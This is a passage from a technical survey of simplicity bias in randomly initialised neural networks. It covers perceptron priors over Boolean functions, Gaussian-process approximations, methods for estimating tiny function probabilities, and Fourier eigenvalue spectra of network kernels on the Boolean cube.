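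The class at t = 3 shows how such differences arise. It contains two kinds of function. In 21 of them, the output is 1 if at least one of two chosen bits is 1 and the other five are 0. In the other 105, a chosen bit must be 1, two further bits must not both be 1, and the remaining four must be 0. Which kind a perceptron computes depends on whether the third-smallest weight is larger in size than the two smallest combined. With uniform weights this happens exactly half the time, so the 21 functions and the 105 functions have equal total probability. Each of the 21 then has a probability of 1/5,376 and each of the 105 has 1/26,880. Formula length doesn't explain the factor of five, because both kinds need six connectives. The 21 functions are more probable because they have more symmetry, so rearranging the input bits produces fewer distinct functions and the same total is divided among fewer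 of them.

Copying a bit is another case with an exact answer. The perceptron copies the last bit if its last weight is positive, all the others are negative, and the last is larger than the rest combined. For weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability is

2^(−n) × ∫₀¹ x^(n−1)/(n−1)! dx = 2^(−n)/n!

On seven bits that is 1 in 645,120, about 212 times the average for functions with t = 64. On five bits it is 3.1 times the average, and Mingard and colleagues found by sampling that normally distributed weights raise this ratio to about 10. A normal distribution occasionally produces one weight much larger than the others, more often than a uniform distribution with fixed limits does. Even so, the overall rank plots for the two distributions were almost indistinguishable, which suggests that the distribution of t largely determines the plots.

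How often the perceptron copies one of its seven input bits depends on the distribution of the weights. If the weights are independent and identically distributed, the probability of copying any given bit is at most 1/896, because the weight on that bit has to be the largest in size. Very heavy-tailed distributions approach this limit. If instead every weight has a size between 1 and 1.1, no weight can outweigh the other six, so the perceptron never copies a bit. The theorem holds in both cases, and every t still has probability 1/128. A sign-symmetric prior must therefore favour low entropy, but it can assign zero probability to some of the simplest functions of high entropy. The preference for simplicity at fixed t was found for particular weight distributions and does not follow from the theorem.

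Mingard and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The weights that produce a given function form a region with flat sides, and each side corresponds to a condition on the weights. A condition can fix the sign of one weight, compare the sizes of two, or be an inequality involving three or more. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that functions with more conditions of the third kind are more complex and less probable. They prove that some functions have as many as n − 2 such conditions, but not that this number determines a function's probability.

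They also point out that the theorem applies to parts of the truth table. If some bits are fixed at 0, the perceptron acts on the m remaining bits as a smaller perceptron, so the number of 1s in that part of the table is uniform from 0 to 2^m − 1. With seven bits, for instance, the output is 0 whenever the last bit is 0 with probability 1/64. This is not evidence of a preference among functions with the same t, because a prior with the same uniform t that placed its 1s at random over the 127 nonzero inputs would also give exactly 1/64.

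### Adding a threshold term

Adding a threshold term b changes the condition for returning 1 to w·x + b > 0. The perceptron can then return either 0 or 1 on the input of all 0s, and t can reach 2^n.

If b is extremely small, it affects the output only on the all-zeros input, where the perceptron now returns 1 half the time. On seven bits, the probability of the constant 0 therefore falls from 1/128 to 1/256. The constant 1, which was impossible before, now also has probability 1/256, and the probability of every value of t in between stays at 1/128.

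Larger thresholds make both constant functions more likely. The perceptron computes the constant 0 only if b is negative and its magnitude is at least the sum of the positive weights. If b and the seven weights all come from the same uniform distribution centred on zero, this has a probability of 3.8 per cent, nearly five times the 1/128 for a perceptron without a threshold term. The constant 1 is equally likely. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, with normal weights of standard deviation 1, the probability of the constant 0 rose towards one half as σ_b increased. In that limit, b alone determines the output for every input. The bias towards low entropy is then strongest, but it is useless for learning because the two constants have almost all of the prior probability.

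### Inputs coded as −1 and +1

The theorem fails if the bits are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Every input x then has an opposite, −x, and since w·(−x) = −(w·x), the perceptron returns 1 for exactly one of the two. With seven bits, t is therefore always 64, so every function the perceptron can compute has the maximum entropy of 1. There are 15,028,134 such functions, based on counts from Gutekunst and colleagues, compared with 347 million when the bits are 0 and 1.

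Recoding the inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 is equivalent to adding a particular threshold term. Each bit y becomes 2y − 1, so the weighted sum becomes 2(w·y) minus the sum of the weights. This is what the perceptron would compute on 0s and 1s with doubled weights and a threshold term determined by the weights. That term always splits the inputs in half. If the threshold term is instead drawn independently of the weights, opposite inputs no longer have to get opposite outputs. Mingard and colleagues saw the bias towards low entropy return when they drew the term with σ_b = 1, and also when they added ReLU layers.

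They regard the exception, the only one they found, as a special result of the perceptron's symmetry. The case is not unusual, however, since Gutekunst and colleagues define threshold functions using −1 and +1. Although this coding holds entropy constant, some functions were still far more probable than others. In samples of small perceptrons with this coding, probability tended to fall as LZ complexity rose, which a preference for low entropy cannot explain.

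## Estimating probabilities too small to count

Counting cannot measure the probability of a function too rare to appear in the sample, and longer inputs make the problem worse. If the 1/rank law held for ten input bits as it does for seven, the most common function would have a probability of 0.14 per cent, and ten billion draws would cover about 2 per cent of the prior, compared with 22 per cent for seven bits.

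For very wide networks, P(f) can be calculated from a table of covariances without sampling until f appears, because the networks' outputs approach a Gaussian distribution.

### How a wide random network becomes a Gaussian process

The output of a network with one hidden layer of N neurons is a threshold term plus a sum of N products, each a random weight times the activation of one hidden neuron. The products are independent and have the same distribution. If the weights have variance σ_w²/N, the variance of the sum stays fixed as N grows, and the sum becomes normal by the central limit theorem. The theorem also applies to several inputs at once, so the outputs on any finite list of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. The weights don't have to be normal, but the output's threshold term does, because it is a single random number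 rather than a sum of many.

Radford Neal described the one-layer case in 1994. Lee, Bahri and colleagues extended it to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017). They let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the first, so that each layer receives inputs that are already Gaussian. Real networks aren't widened one layer at a time. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lets all the layers widen together, but its proof assumes particular growth rates for their widths.

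### The kernel recursion

All the constants have mean zero, so the outputs do too, and the Gaussian process depends only on its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance of the outputs on inputs x and x′. The kernel follows from a layer-by-layer calculation:

- K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/n
- Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)], for l = 1, …, L

Here n is the number of input bits, L is the number of hidden layers, and φ is the activation function (earlier written σ, which now denotes standard deviations). The pair (u, v) is Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). These three values are all that is needed from one layer to compute the kernel for x and x′ at the next. The kernel of the network's output is K^L.

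For ReLU, the expectation has an exact formula. If c is the correlation between u and v, then

E[φ(u)φ(v)] = √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′)) × [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / (2π).

With zero threshold terms, σ_w cancels when the covariance is divided by the standard deviations, which leaves a rule for the correlation alone:

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π.

The seven-bit inputs 1110000 and 1101000, for example, each contain three 1s and share two of them, so their correlation starts at 2/3. One hidden layer raises it to 0.725 and a second to 0.769. For two inputs with no 1s in common, the correlation starts at 0 and rises to 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer.

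Computing the kernel takes little computation. When the activation function has an exact formula, the work grows with the number of layers and the square of the number of inputs, according to *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019). If the bits are −1 and 1, the kernel depends only on how many bits differ between the two inputs, so the 128-by-128 table for seven bits contains just eight distinct numbers. For activation functions without a formula, Lee and colleagues computed the expectation numerically on a grid and looked up values from it. Building the grid took under eight minutes on six processors, and the table for 50,000 images of handwritten digits then took 90 to 140 seconds per layer on 64 processors.

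### From the kernel to P(f)

The network returns 1 when its final number is positive, so a truth table is a pattern of signs. P(f) therefore becomes the probability that a Gaussian vector, with one entry per input and covariances given by the kernel, has the signs that f requires. The vectors with a given sign pattern fill one orthant, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a quadrant.

Two inputs make a case that geometry can solve. Any two normal variables with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ can be written as the projections of one random point in the plane onto two directions separated by an angle of arccos ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Its projections have opposite signs in two wedges, each as wide as that angle, so the labels differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π. They agree with probability

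1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This probability is one half at ρ = 0 and about 0.86 at ρ = 0.9. For the two seven-bit inputs above, the correlation is 0.769, so an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers gives them the same label about 78 per cent of the time.

There is also an exact formula for three inputs. All three outputs are positive with probability

1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁₂ + arcsin ρ₁₃ + arcsin ρ₂₃)/(4π),

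and for any other pattern one reverses the sign of ρ for each pair of inputs with different labels. That is enough to calculate the whole prior over functions of two bits when there are no threshold terms, because the output on 00 is then always 0 and only 01, 10 and 11 remain.

For a perceptron with normal weights, the outputs are exactly Gaussian, even without taking an infinite-width limit. The correlation is 0 between 01 and 10, and 0.707 between each of them and 11. With these correlations, the formula gives the same probabilities as the earlier hand calculation. Adding an infinitely wide layer of ReLU neurons changes the correlations to 0.318 and 0.755, which gives the following result.

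| Functions of two bits | Perceptron | One infinitely wide ReLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| constant 0, OR | 0.250 each | 0.287 each |
| x₁, x₂, "x₁ and not x₂", "x₂ and not x₁" | 0.125 each | 0.099 each |
| AND, XOR | 0 | 0.0145 each |

The hidden layer lets the network compute AND and XOR, but each is still about 20 times less likely than OR. The constant 0 function and OR both become more likely than they were for the perceptron, even though the network can now compute more functions.

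### The Laplace and expectation-propagation approximations

No comparable formula exists for a general Gaussian vector with many more entries, and a function of seven bits requires the probability of one orthant out of 2^128. One could draw vectors from the Gaussian process and count their sign patterns, but this would miss rare functions just as counting networks does. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore approximated the integral

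P(f) = ∫ N(z; 0, K) ∏ᵢ 1[zᵢ has the sign that f requires] dz,

where N(z; 0, K) is the Gaussian density and the product has one factor for each input.

The Laplace approximation finds the highest point of the integrand and replaces the integrand with a Gaussian that has the same height and curvature there. An abrupt cut-off has no usable curvature, so the group first replaced each cut-off with a smooth S-shaped curve. The approximation is less accurate when the integrand is lopsided, because most of the area may then lie away from the peak.

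Expectation propagation replaces each cut-off with a Gaussian-shaped factor whose height, centre and width can be adjusted. For one input at a time, the algorithm replaces the factor with the original cut-off (or its smooth version) and calculates the area, mean and variance of the result, which is easy because only one variable is involved. It then adjusts the factor to reproduce those three numbers. It cycles through the inputs until the factors settle. The product of the factors and the density is Gaussian in shape, and its area is the estimate of P(f).

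Either method can estimate a probability of 10^−200 as easily as 10^−2, but in the usual implementation the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs. This is manageable for 128 inputs, but a function of 20 bits has about a million inputs, so its covariance table would have about 10^12 entries. For images, researchers choose a limited set of them and estimate the probability of one labelling of that set, which is the total probability of all functions that produce those labels.

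### How well the approximations match sampled networks

The estimate relies on two approximations, which Valle Pérez and colleagues tested separately. They drew 10^7 random networks with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU neurons each and σ_w = σ_b = 1, and recorded how each network labelled the same ten random images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then drew labellings from the corresponding Gaussian process and compared the frequencies. They judged the agreement "extremely good", although the networks were far from infinitely wide.

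Ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings, so this check covers probabilities down to about 10^−7. The plot shows only labellings that occurred in both samples, which could hide disagreements among the rarest ones. The network was also much wider than the one in the Boolean experiment, which had 40 neurons per layer and 128 inputs to label.

A derivation by Lee and colleagues explains why width matters. If the weights and threshold terms are Gaussian, each layer is exactly Gaussian at any width, given the activations of the previous layer. The kernel varies between finite networks because each layer computes it as an average over only N neurons, and the variance of that average shrinks as 1/N. For ReLU with no threshold terms, the variance that the first hidden layer passes on for a single input fluctuates between networks by about 35 per cent at a width of 40 and about 8 per cent at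 784. Rescaling all the outputs together changes no labels, so only the part of this fluctuation that alters correlations affects P(f).

A finite network's prior is therefore an average of orthant probabilities over many slightly different kernels. For a common function, this average should be close to the infinite-width value. For a very rare one, a few unusual kernels could account for most of the average, so a small error in the kernel might cause a large error in P(f). The ten-image test cannot rule this out. A network may also be too narrow to compute a function. With a single hidden ReLU neuron and no threshold terms, XOR has probability 0, compared with 1.45 per cent in the infinite-width limit.

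*Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) raises a different objection, that infinitely wide networks are less relevant in practice because they perform worse. This is a reason to doubt that the infinite-width limit describes trained networks, but it is irrelevant to how closely the limit matches the prior of random networks.

The second check compared the Laplace and expectation-propagation estimates with the frequencies from the sampled networks for the same ten images, and both estimates correlated with the frequencies. On sets of 1,000 images, where counting is impossible, the logarithms of the two estimates differed by less than about 10 per cent. For a probability near 10^−200, however, a 10 per cent difference in the logarithm is a factor of 10^20 in the probability. Both estimates could also be wrong even where they agree.

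Valle Pérez and colleagues (2018) remarked that expectation propagation "appears to overestimate probabilities". *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) cites that paper in support of the opposite claim, that the method underestimates probabilities by a power law, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate is roughly a straight-line function of the true logarithm. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) also describes the error as systematic and following a power law. The claim of underestimation has better support, because Mingard and colleagues compared the estimates with direct sampling on small Boolean problems, where sampling error can be controlled. The underestimate was worst for complex target functions. But the comparison used probabilities conditional on training data, each a ratio of two estimates, so it doesn't show whether the method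 overestimates or underestimates P(f) itself.

Under a power law, the estimates still rank functions correctly, but they can stretch or compress the range of the prior. For instance, if every logarithm were 20 per cent too large in size, a true range of 50 orders of magnitude would look like 60. This fits Mingard and colleagues' conclusion that the method estimates relative probabilities reasonably well and absolute ones less well. In most experiments, they rescaled the estimates so that the probabilities of the functions they found added up to 1. The scaling factor was 3.59 for a fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for a dataset called ionosphere, and 115,000 for an LSTM, a type of network that reads its input as a sequence. Rescaling multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so it cannot correct a power-law error.

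They could also avoid expectation propagation by treating the labels as numerical targets of −1 and 1 with a little Gaussian noise. The distribution of the outputs given the training data is then exactly Gaussian, so one can sample outputs, convert them to labels and count how often each labelling appears. This introduces no further approximation to the integral, but it changes how the training data enter the calculation, and it can estimate probabilities only for labellings common enough to appear in the sample.

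### The volume around one trained network

A large network has too many possible inputs to list. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) therefore start from one trained network and estimate the probability that randomly drawn weights will be close to its weights and produce a network that behaves almost identically. They call this probability the local volume.

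Their neighbourhood contains every point they can reach by moving in a straight line from the trained weights without changing the network's behaviour by more than a set cut-off. They measure the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over a sample of inputs. To estimate the volume, they pick a random direction, find the distance r at which the change reaches the cut-off, and repeat with new directions. In a space of d parameters, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^d. A weighted version of the same calculation gives the neighbourhood's probability under the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network.

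The exponent d causes the main difficulty. With a million parameters, a direction that reaches 1 per cent farther than another counts about 10^4321 times as much, so a few extremely rare directions dominate the average. The estimator is correct on average but almost always far too low, by millions of orders of magnitude according to Scherlis and Belrose. In practice, the result nearly equals the largest single value in the sample. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^−m, so the result is a reliable lower bound.

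Sampling more often along directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling, can raise the bound. Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores numbers that indicate these directions, and using them gave clearly higher estimates. The full table of second derivatives should contain more information, but it hardly helped on a small test network of 4,810 parameters. The true value is unknown, so the remaining error can't be measured.

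For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or about 12 orders of magnitude for each of its 31 million parameters. This estimate depends heavily on the cut-off, which was 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The estimated volume was roughly proportional to the cut-off raised to the power of half the number of parameters, so a cut-off ten times smaller would lower the probability by about another 15 million orders of magnitude.

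Local volume also differs from P(f). Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged but moves the network to another part of parameter space. A network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons each has about 7 × 10^95 such copies of each solution, all equally probable. Local volume normally includes only one of them, whereas P(f) includes them all, plus every unrelated set of weights that gives the same truth table.

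### Grouping networks by accuracy

Pakman and colleagues estimated the volume of a much broader class of weight settings, those with given accuracies on the training and test data. Drawing random weights until a network fits the training data soon fails here, and earlier experiments that used this method stopped at 32 examples with two possible labels. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 examples with ten labels by using the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics for estimating quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude.

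The networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. The algorithm keeps a running estimate g of how many weight settings produce each pair of accuracies. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, typically three to nine. It accepts the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if that ratio exceeds 1, so the walk favours pairs with low estimates. It then multiplies g for the current pair by a factor greater than 1, which makes another visit less likely. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, the algorithm moves the factor closer to 1 and continues. By the end, the ratios between the values of g estimate the ratios between the true numbers of weight settings.

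The method gives only ratios between values of g. If the walk covered every possible pair of accuracies, these values would add up to the total number of weight settings, which would fix their scale. But Pakman and colleagues restricted the walk to networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a range ten percentage points wide, to keep the computation manageable. They show the random error by plotting four independent runs for one of their networks. Each run with 300 or 600 training examples took 274 to 645 hours, using four or six parallel walks, each on its own graphics processor.

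### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it estimates | Main error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting random networks | P(f) for a whole function | Misses functions much rarer than one in the number of draws | 10^10 draws in the largest seven-bit run |
| Counting draws from the Gaussian process | Probability of a function or labelling at infinite width | Same limit on rare functions, plus finite-width error | 10^7 network draws in the ten-image check |
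| Gaussian process with Laplace | Same, with no lower limit on probability | Finite width, plus an unknown error that is usually larger than for expectation propagation | Grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs |
| Gaussian process with expectation propagation | Same, with no lower limit on probability | Finite width, plus a systematic error resembling a power law | Grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs |
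| Local volume (Scherlis and Belrose) | Probability of landing near one trained network | Too low by an unknown and possibly enormous factor | 100 to 3,000 random directions per network |
| Wang-Landau (Pakman and colleagues) | Relative volume of all weights with given training and test accuracy | Unknown overall scale, and variation between runs | 274 to 645 hours per run on four or six graphics processors |

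## Kernel eigenvalues on the Boolean cube

If the input bits are −1 and 1, a change of coordinates makes it easier to see whether a wide random network favours simple functions, which is hard to tell from the kernel's table of covariances. The new coordinates split every function into parts that involve no input bits, one bit, two bits and so on, and the parts of a random network's output are statistically independent. Yang and Salman used this to examine whether the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues had found in ReLU networks holds more widely.

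### Fourier expansion and degree

Suppose that both the inputs and the outputs use −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1. The inputs are then the corners of an n-dimensional cube, {−1, 1}^n. For any set S of input positions, let χ_S(x) be the product of the bits in S, with χ_S = 1 if S is empty. There are 2^n such products, and every function on the cube, including functions with real-number outputs, is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way:

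f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x).

The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion. Yang and Salman give the example of majority on three bits:

maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three bits are 1, the sum is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If one of them is −1, the first three terms add up to 1/2 and the last term adds another 1/2, so the sum is again 1.

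The degree of a term is the number of bits it multiplies. For a function with outputs −1 and 1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, a standard result that *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reviews. Each squared coefficient is therefore its term's share of the function, called the term's weight. Three-bit majority has three quarters of its weight at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3.

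*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) defines the degree of a function as the highest degree among its terms with nonzero coefficients. Degree alone is a poor measure of complexity, because about 93 per cent of all functions of seven bits have degree 7, and so does the AND of all seven bits, which is nearly constant. The distribution of weight across degrees is more informative, since AND has 97 per cent of its weight at degree 0 and parity has all of its weight at degree 7. This distribution also determines the sensitivity, which equals the weighted average degree divided by n. For the majority of three bits, the sensitivity is (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3)/3 = 1/2.

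### The eigenvalue theorem

When input bits are −1 or 1, the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on r, the number of bits in which two n-bit inputs x and x′ differ. It can therefore be written as Φ(c), where c = x·x′/n = 1 − 2r/n.

A function is an eigenfunction of the kernel if averaging it against the kernel returns the same function multiplied by a constant, the eigenvalue. Yang and Salman proved that every product χ_S is an eigenfunction, whatever the network's depth and activation function, and that its eigenvalue depends only on its degree k:

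average over y of K(x, y) χ_S(y) = μ_k χ_S(x).

To prove this, let z be the product of x and y, multiplied bit by bit. The sum of the bits of z is x·y, so the kernel's value depends only on z. Since the square of every bit is 1, χ_S(y) = χ_S(x)χ_S(z). As y runs through all inputs, so does z, and the average of Φ(x·y/n)χ_S(y) over y therefore equals χ_S(x) times the average of Φ(Σzᵢ/n)χ_S(z) over z. The second factor doesn't depend on x, and permuting the bits shows that it is the same for every set S of size k.

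The eigenvalues describe the number that an infinitely wide random network produces before the cut-off turns it into a bit. That number can be written as

g(x) = Σ_S √μ_k ω_S χ_S(x), where k is the size of S

and the ω's are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. The eigenvalue μ_k is therefore the expected square of the coefficient of any one term of degree k. If μ₀ is much larger than all the others combined, a typical random network is close to constant.

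### The case of two bits

Two inputs of two bits can differ in no bits, one bit or both, so only Φ(1), Φ(0) and Φ(−1) matter. Averaging over the four possible z gives

- μ₀ = [Φ(1) + 2Φ(0) + Φ(−1)]/4
- μ₁ = [Φ(1) − Φ(−1)]/4
- μ₂ = [Φ(1) − 2Φ(0) + Φ(−1)]/4

These belong to the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ terms. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) uses the coefficients of the same four terms to describe two-input logic gates. Scaling each kernel so that Φ(1) = 1 gives the following values.

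| Kernel | Φ(0) | Φ(−1) | μ₀ | μ₁ | μ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (perceptron, no threshold term) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One hidden ReLU layer, no threshold terms | 0.318 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| White noise | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The perceptron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which has no constant term and no x₁x₂ term. With white noise, the outputs on different inputs are independent, so the cut-off gives all 16 functions the same probability. The ReLU network lies between the two. Its output has all four terms, but the expected square of the constant term is 4.5 times that of the x₁x₂ term.

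### The general formula and the ordering of eigenvalues

For n bits, the same averaging gives

μ_k = 2^(−n) Σ_r C_r Φ(1 − 2r/n),

where r runs from 0 to n and C_r is the coefficient of t^r in the polynomial (1 − t)^k (1 + t)^(n−k). For k = 0, the C_r are the numbers of inputs at each distance r, and μ₀ is the plain average of the kernel. For higher k, some of them are negative. On seven bits, the formula turns the eight values of the kernel into eight eigenvalues. The alternating signs cause rounding errors when n is large, so Yang and Salman rearranged the sum to take differences between neighbouring values of Φ first. This let them compute low-degree eigenvalues for 128 bits.

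They also proved that the eigenvalues cannot rise along either of two sequences:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

The theorem compares eigenvalues only between degrees of the same parity, although the introduction to their paper states more broadly that more complex terms cannot have larger eigenvalues than less complex ones. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) also restates the theorem with the parity restriction.

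The split follows from the power series of Φ, which has no negative coefficients for a network's kernel. The eigenvalues of a sum of kernels are the sums of their eigenvalues, so we can consider one power at a time. Suppose we pick m of the n positions at random, with repetition allowed. For the kernel c^m, μ_k is the probability that k particular positions each come up an odd number of times and all the others an even number of times. This can happen only if m and k are both even or both odd, so even powers contribute only to even degrees and odd powers only to odd degrees. Yang and Salman showed that, within each sequence, μ_(k−2) − μ_k equals a nonnegative factor times an eigenvalue of the same power on n − 2 bits, so it cannot be negative. On two bits, for example, μ₀ − μ₂ is Φ(0).

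No such rule holds between even and odd degrees. For example, the perceptron has μ₀ = 0 and a positive μ₁. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no threshold terms, the only odd power of c in Φ is c itself, so on seven bits the eigenvalues at degrees 3, 5 and 7 are zero while those at degrees 4 and 6 are positive.

The theorem also allows eigenvalues to be equal. Yang and Salman found that all the odd eigenvalues were equal in a very deep network with large weights, no threshold terms and erf, an S-shaped function like tanh, as its activation function. They therefore describe the theorem as showing simplicity bias in a "very weak sense".

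### Variance at each degree

An eigenvalue refers to a single term, but there are many more terms at middle degrees than at low ones. The variance at degree k is the eigenvalue multiplied by the number of terms, and dividing by the total gives what Yang and Salman call the fractional variance:

share at degree k = (n choose k) μ_k / Σⱼ (n choose j) μⱼ.

In the two-bit ReLU example, the constant has the largest eigenvalue, but degree 1 has the largest share of the variance, 50 per cent against the constant's 41, because it has two terms. The ordering theorem therefore doesn't imply that the shares fall as the degree rises. White noise on seven bits has equal eigenvalues, but 55 per cent of its variance is at degrees 3 and 4 and less than 1 per cent is at degree 0.

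Yang and Salman computed the spectra of networks with two hidden layers on seven bits. For ReLU with σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, they found that degree 0 accounts for more than 80 per cent of the variance. The kernel recursion gives this figure.

| Degree | Number of terms | Eigenvalue (total variance = 1) | Share of variance | Share for white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.839 | 83.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.0186 | 13.0% | 5.5% |
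| 2 | 21 | 0.0012 | 2.4% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 35 | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 27.3% |
| 4 to 7 | 64 | below 0.0001 | 0.2% | 50.0% |

This explains much of what the sampling experiments found. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 finite networks with these settings, each with 40 neurons per hidden layer, and more than 10 per cent of them computed the same function. That is about ten times the share the 1/rank law gives the most common function, so the law can fail badly at the top of the ranking. The threshold terms contribute a good deal to this result, since without them the same infinitely wide network has only 51 per cent of its variance at degree 0.

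The eigenvalue theorem does not apply exactly to the original experiments, which used bits of 0 and 1. With these values, inputs have different lengths, and the kernel depends on those lengths as well as on the number of bits that differ. Yang and Salman repeated their sampling with 0 and 1 and again saw a strong bias in ReLU networks. They had expected this coding to strengthen the preference for low degrees because it acts like an extra threshold term in the first layer.

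As n grows, the share at each fixed degree k approaches the coefficient of c^k in the power series of Φ, divided by Φ(1). For one hidden ReLU layer without threshold terms, the limits are 32 per cent at degree 0, 50 per cent at degree 1, 16 per cent at degree 2, zero at degree 3 and 1.3 per cent at degree 4. Yang and Salman proved that the leading eigenvalues approach the same limits if the inputs are normally distributed or spread evenly over a sphere. *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (2025) gives explicit eigenvalues for such a layer with normally distributed inputs. The nearly constant, linear and quadratic terms have the same limiting shares as degrees 0, 1 and 2.

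Yang and Salman also tested whether the shares predict how well trained networks generalize. They trained ReLU networks with layers of 1,000 neurons to reproduce random polynomials on 128 bits, each a sum of ten terms of the same degree. The lowest error on new inputs tended to be smaller when the kernel had a larger share of its variance at that degree. But the relation was loose, and it varied with the degree and with whether they trained all the layers or only the last. Training all layers requires a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which has the same eigenfunctions but usually puts more of its variance at high degrees.

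### How the cut-off mixes degrees

The eigenvalues describe the network's output before the cut-off that turns it into a Boolean function, and the cut-off changes the spectrum. For example, a perceptron with three equal positive weights computes a multiple of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is entirely of degree 1. Taking the sign gives the majority function, which has a quarter of its Fourier weight at degree 3.

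Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that a Boolean function with almost all its weight at degrees 0 and 1 must be close to a constant, a copy of one bit or the negation of one bit (summarised in *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century*, 2026). A perceptron that computes a function not close to any of these must therefore put substantial weight at higher degrees.

The average effect of the cut-off has an exact formula for infinitely wide networks. If two outputs have correlation ρ, the average product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ. This average also depends only on c, so the formula for μ_k gives the average weight at each degree after the cut-off. On two bits, the ReLU network's weight falls from 0.41 to 0.35 at degree 0 and rises from 0.09 to 0.15 at degree 2. For a perceptron with very many inputs and no threshold term, 64 per cent of the weight stays at degree 1 and the rest moves to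 higher odd degrees.

For the seven-bit ReLU network in the table, degree 0 has 84 per cent of the variance before the cut-off and 64 per cent of the average weight after it. The share at degree 2 rises from 2.4 to 7.9 per cent, and the share at degrees 3 and above rises from 0.7 to 11.4 per cent. Yang and Salman's expectation that the cut-off brings a typical network closer to constant can still hold, because networks with a large constant part also have large outputs and so dominate the variance, whereas every network counts equally after the cut-off. The preference for low degrees is strong both before and after the cut-off, since a uniform prior would put less than 1 per cent of the weight at degree 0 and 77 per cent at degrees 3 to 6.

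Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, worked directly with the function after the cut-off. In a spiking network, each neuron adds up its input over several time steps and sends a signal whenever the total crosses a threshold. They bounded the probability that the network's answer changes when each input bit flips independently with probability ν. A known theorem says that the weight above degree 1/ν is at most three times that probability. They concluded that, for random weights and layers as wide as the input, the expected weight above degree √(n log n) goes to zero as n grows.

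That result concerns very large n. The bound gets weaker with more layers or time steps. Even for a single layer, and with the bound's unknown constant set to 1, it falls below 100 per cent at that degree only when n exceeds about 10^46. Simulations are more useful evidence for realistic sizes. Araya and colleagues ran simulations with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 input bits and ν = 1/√n, and found that flipped bits seldom changed the output of a single random neuron. Five-layer networks were more sensitive, but less so than the bound suggests.

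### From the spectrum to single functions

Inverting the eigenvalue formula recovers the kernel, so the eigenvalues determine P(f) in the infinite-width limit. But finding P(f) requires computing an orthant probability, and the eigenvalues alone can be misleading. For the two-bit ReLU network, numerical integration gives the following prior, which differs from the earlier figures for a ReLU layer because the bits are now −1 and 1.

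| Functions of two bits | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| constant 0, constant 1 | 0.120 |
| x₁, x₂ and their negations | 0.068 |
| the eight functions with one or three 1s, such as AND and OR | 0.057 |
| XOR and its negation | 0.017 |

XOR and its negation are the only functions that consist entirely of the degree-2 term, but they contribute less than a quarter of the average weight at degree 2. The rest comes from functions such as AND, which has a quarter of its weight in each of the four terms. XOR can therefore be rare even when the degree-2 eigenvalue is sizeable.

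A function's low-degree coefficients usually don't identify it either, as *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions* (2026) shows by counting. On seven bits, each coefficient can take at most 129 values, so the eight coefficients of degrees 0 and 1 have at most 129^8, or about 8 × 10^16, combinations. There are far more functions than that (2^128), so nearly all functions share these coefficients with others.

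### Degree and other kinds of simplicity

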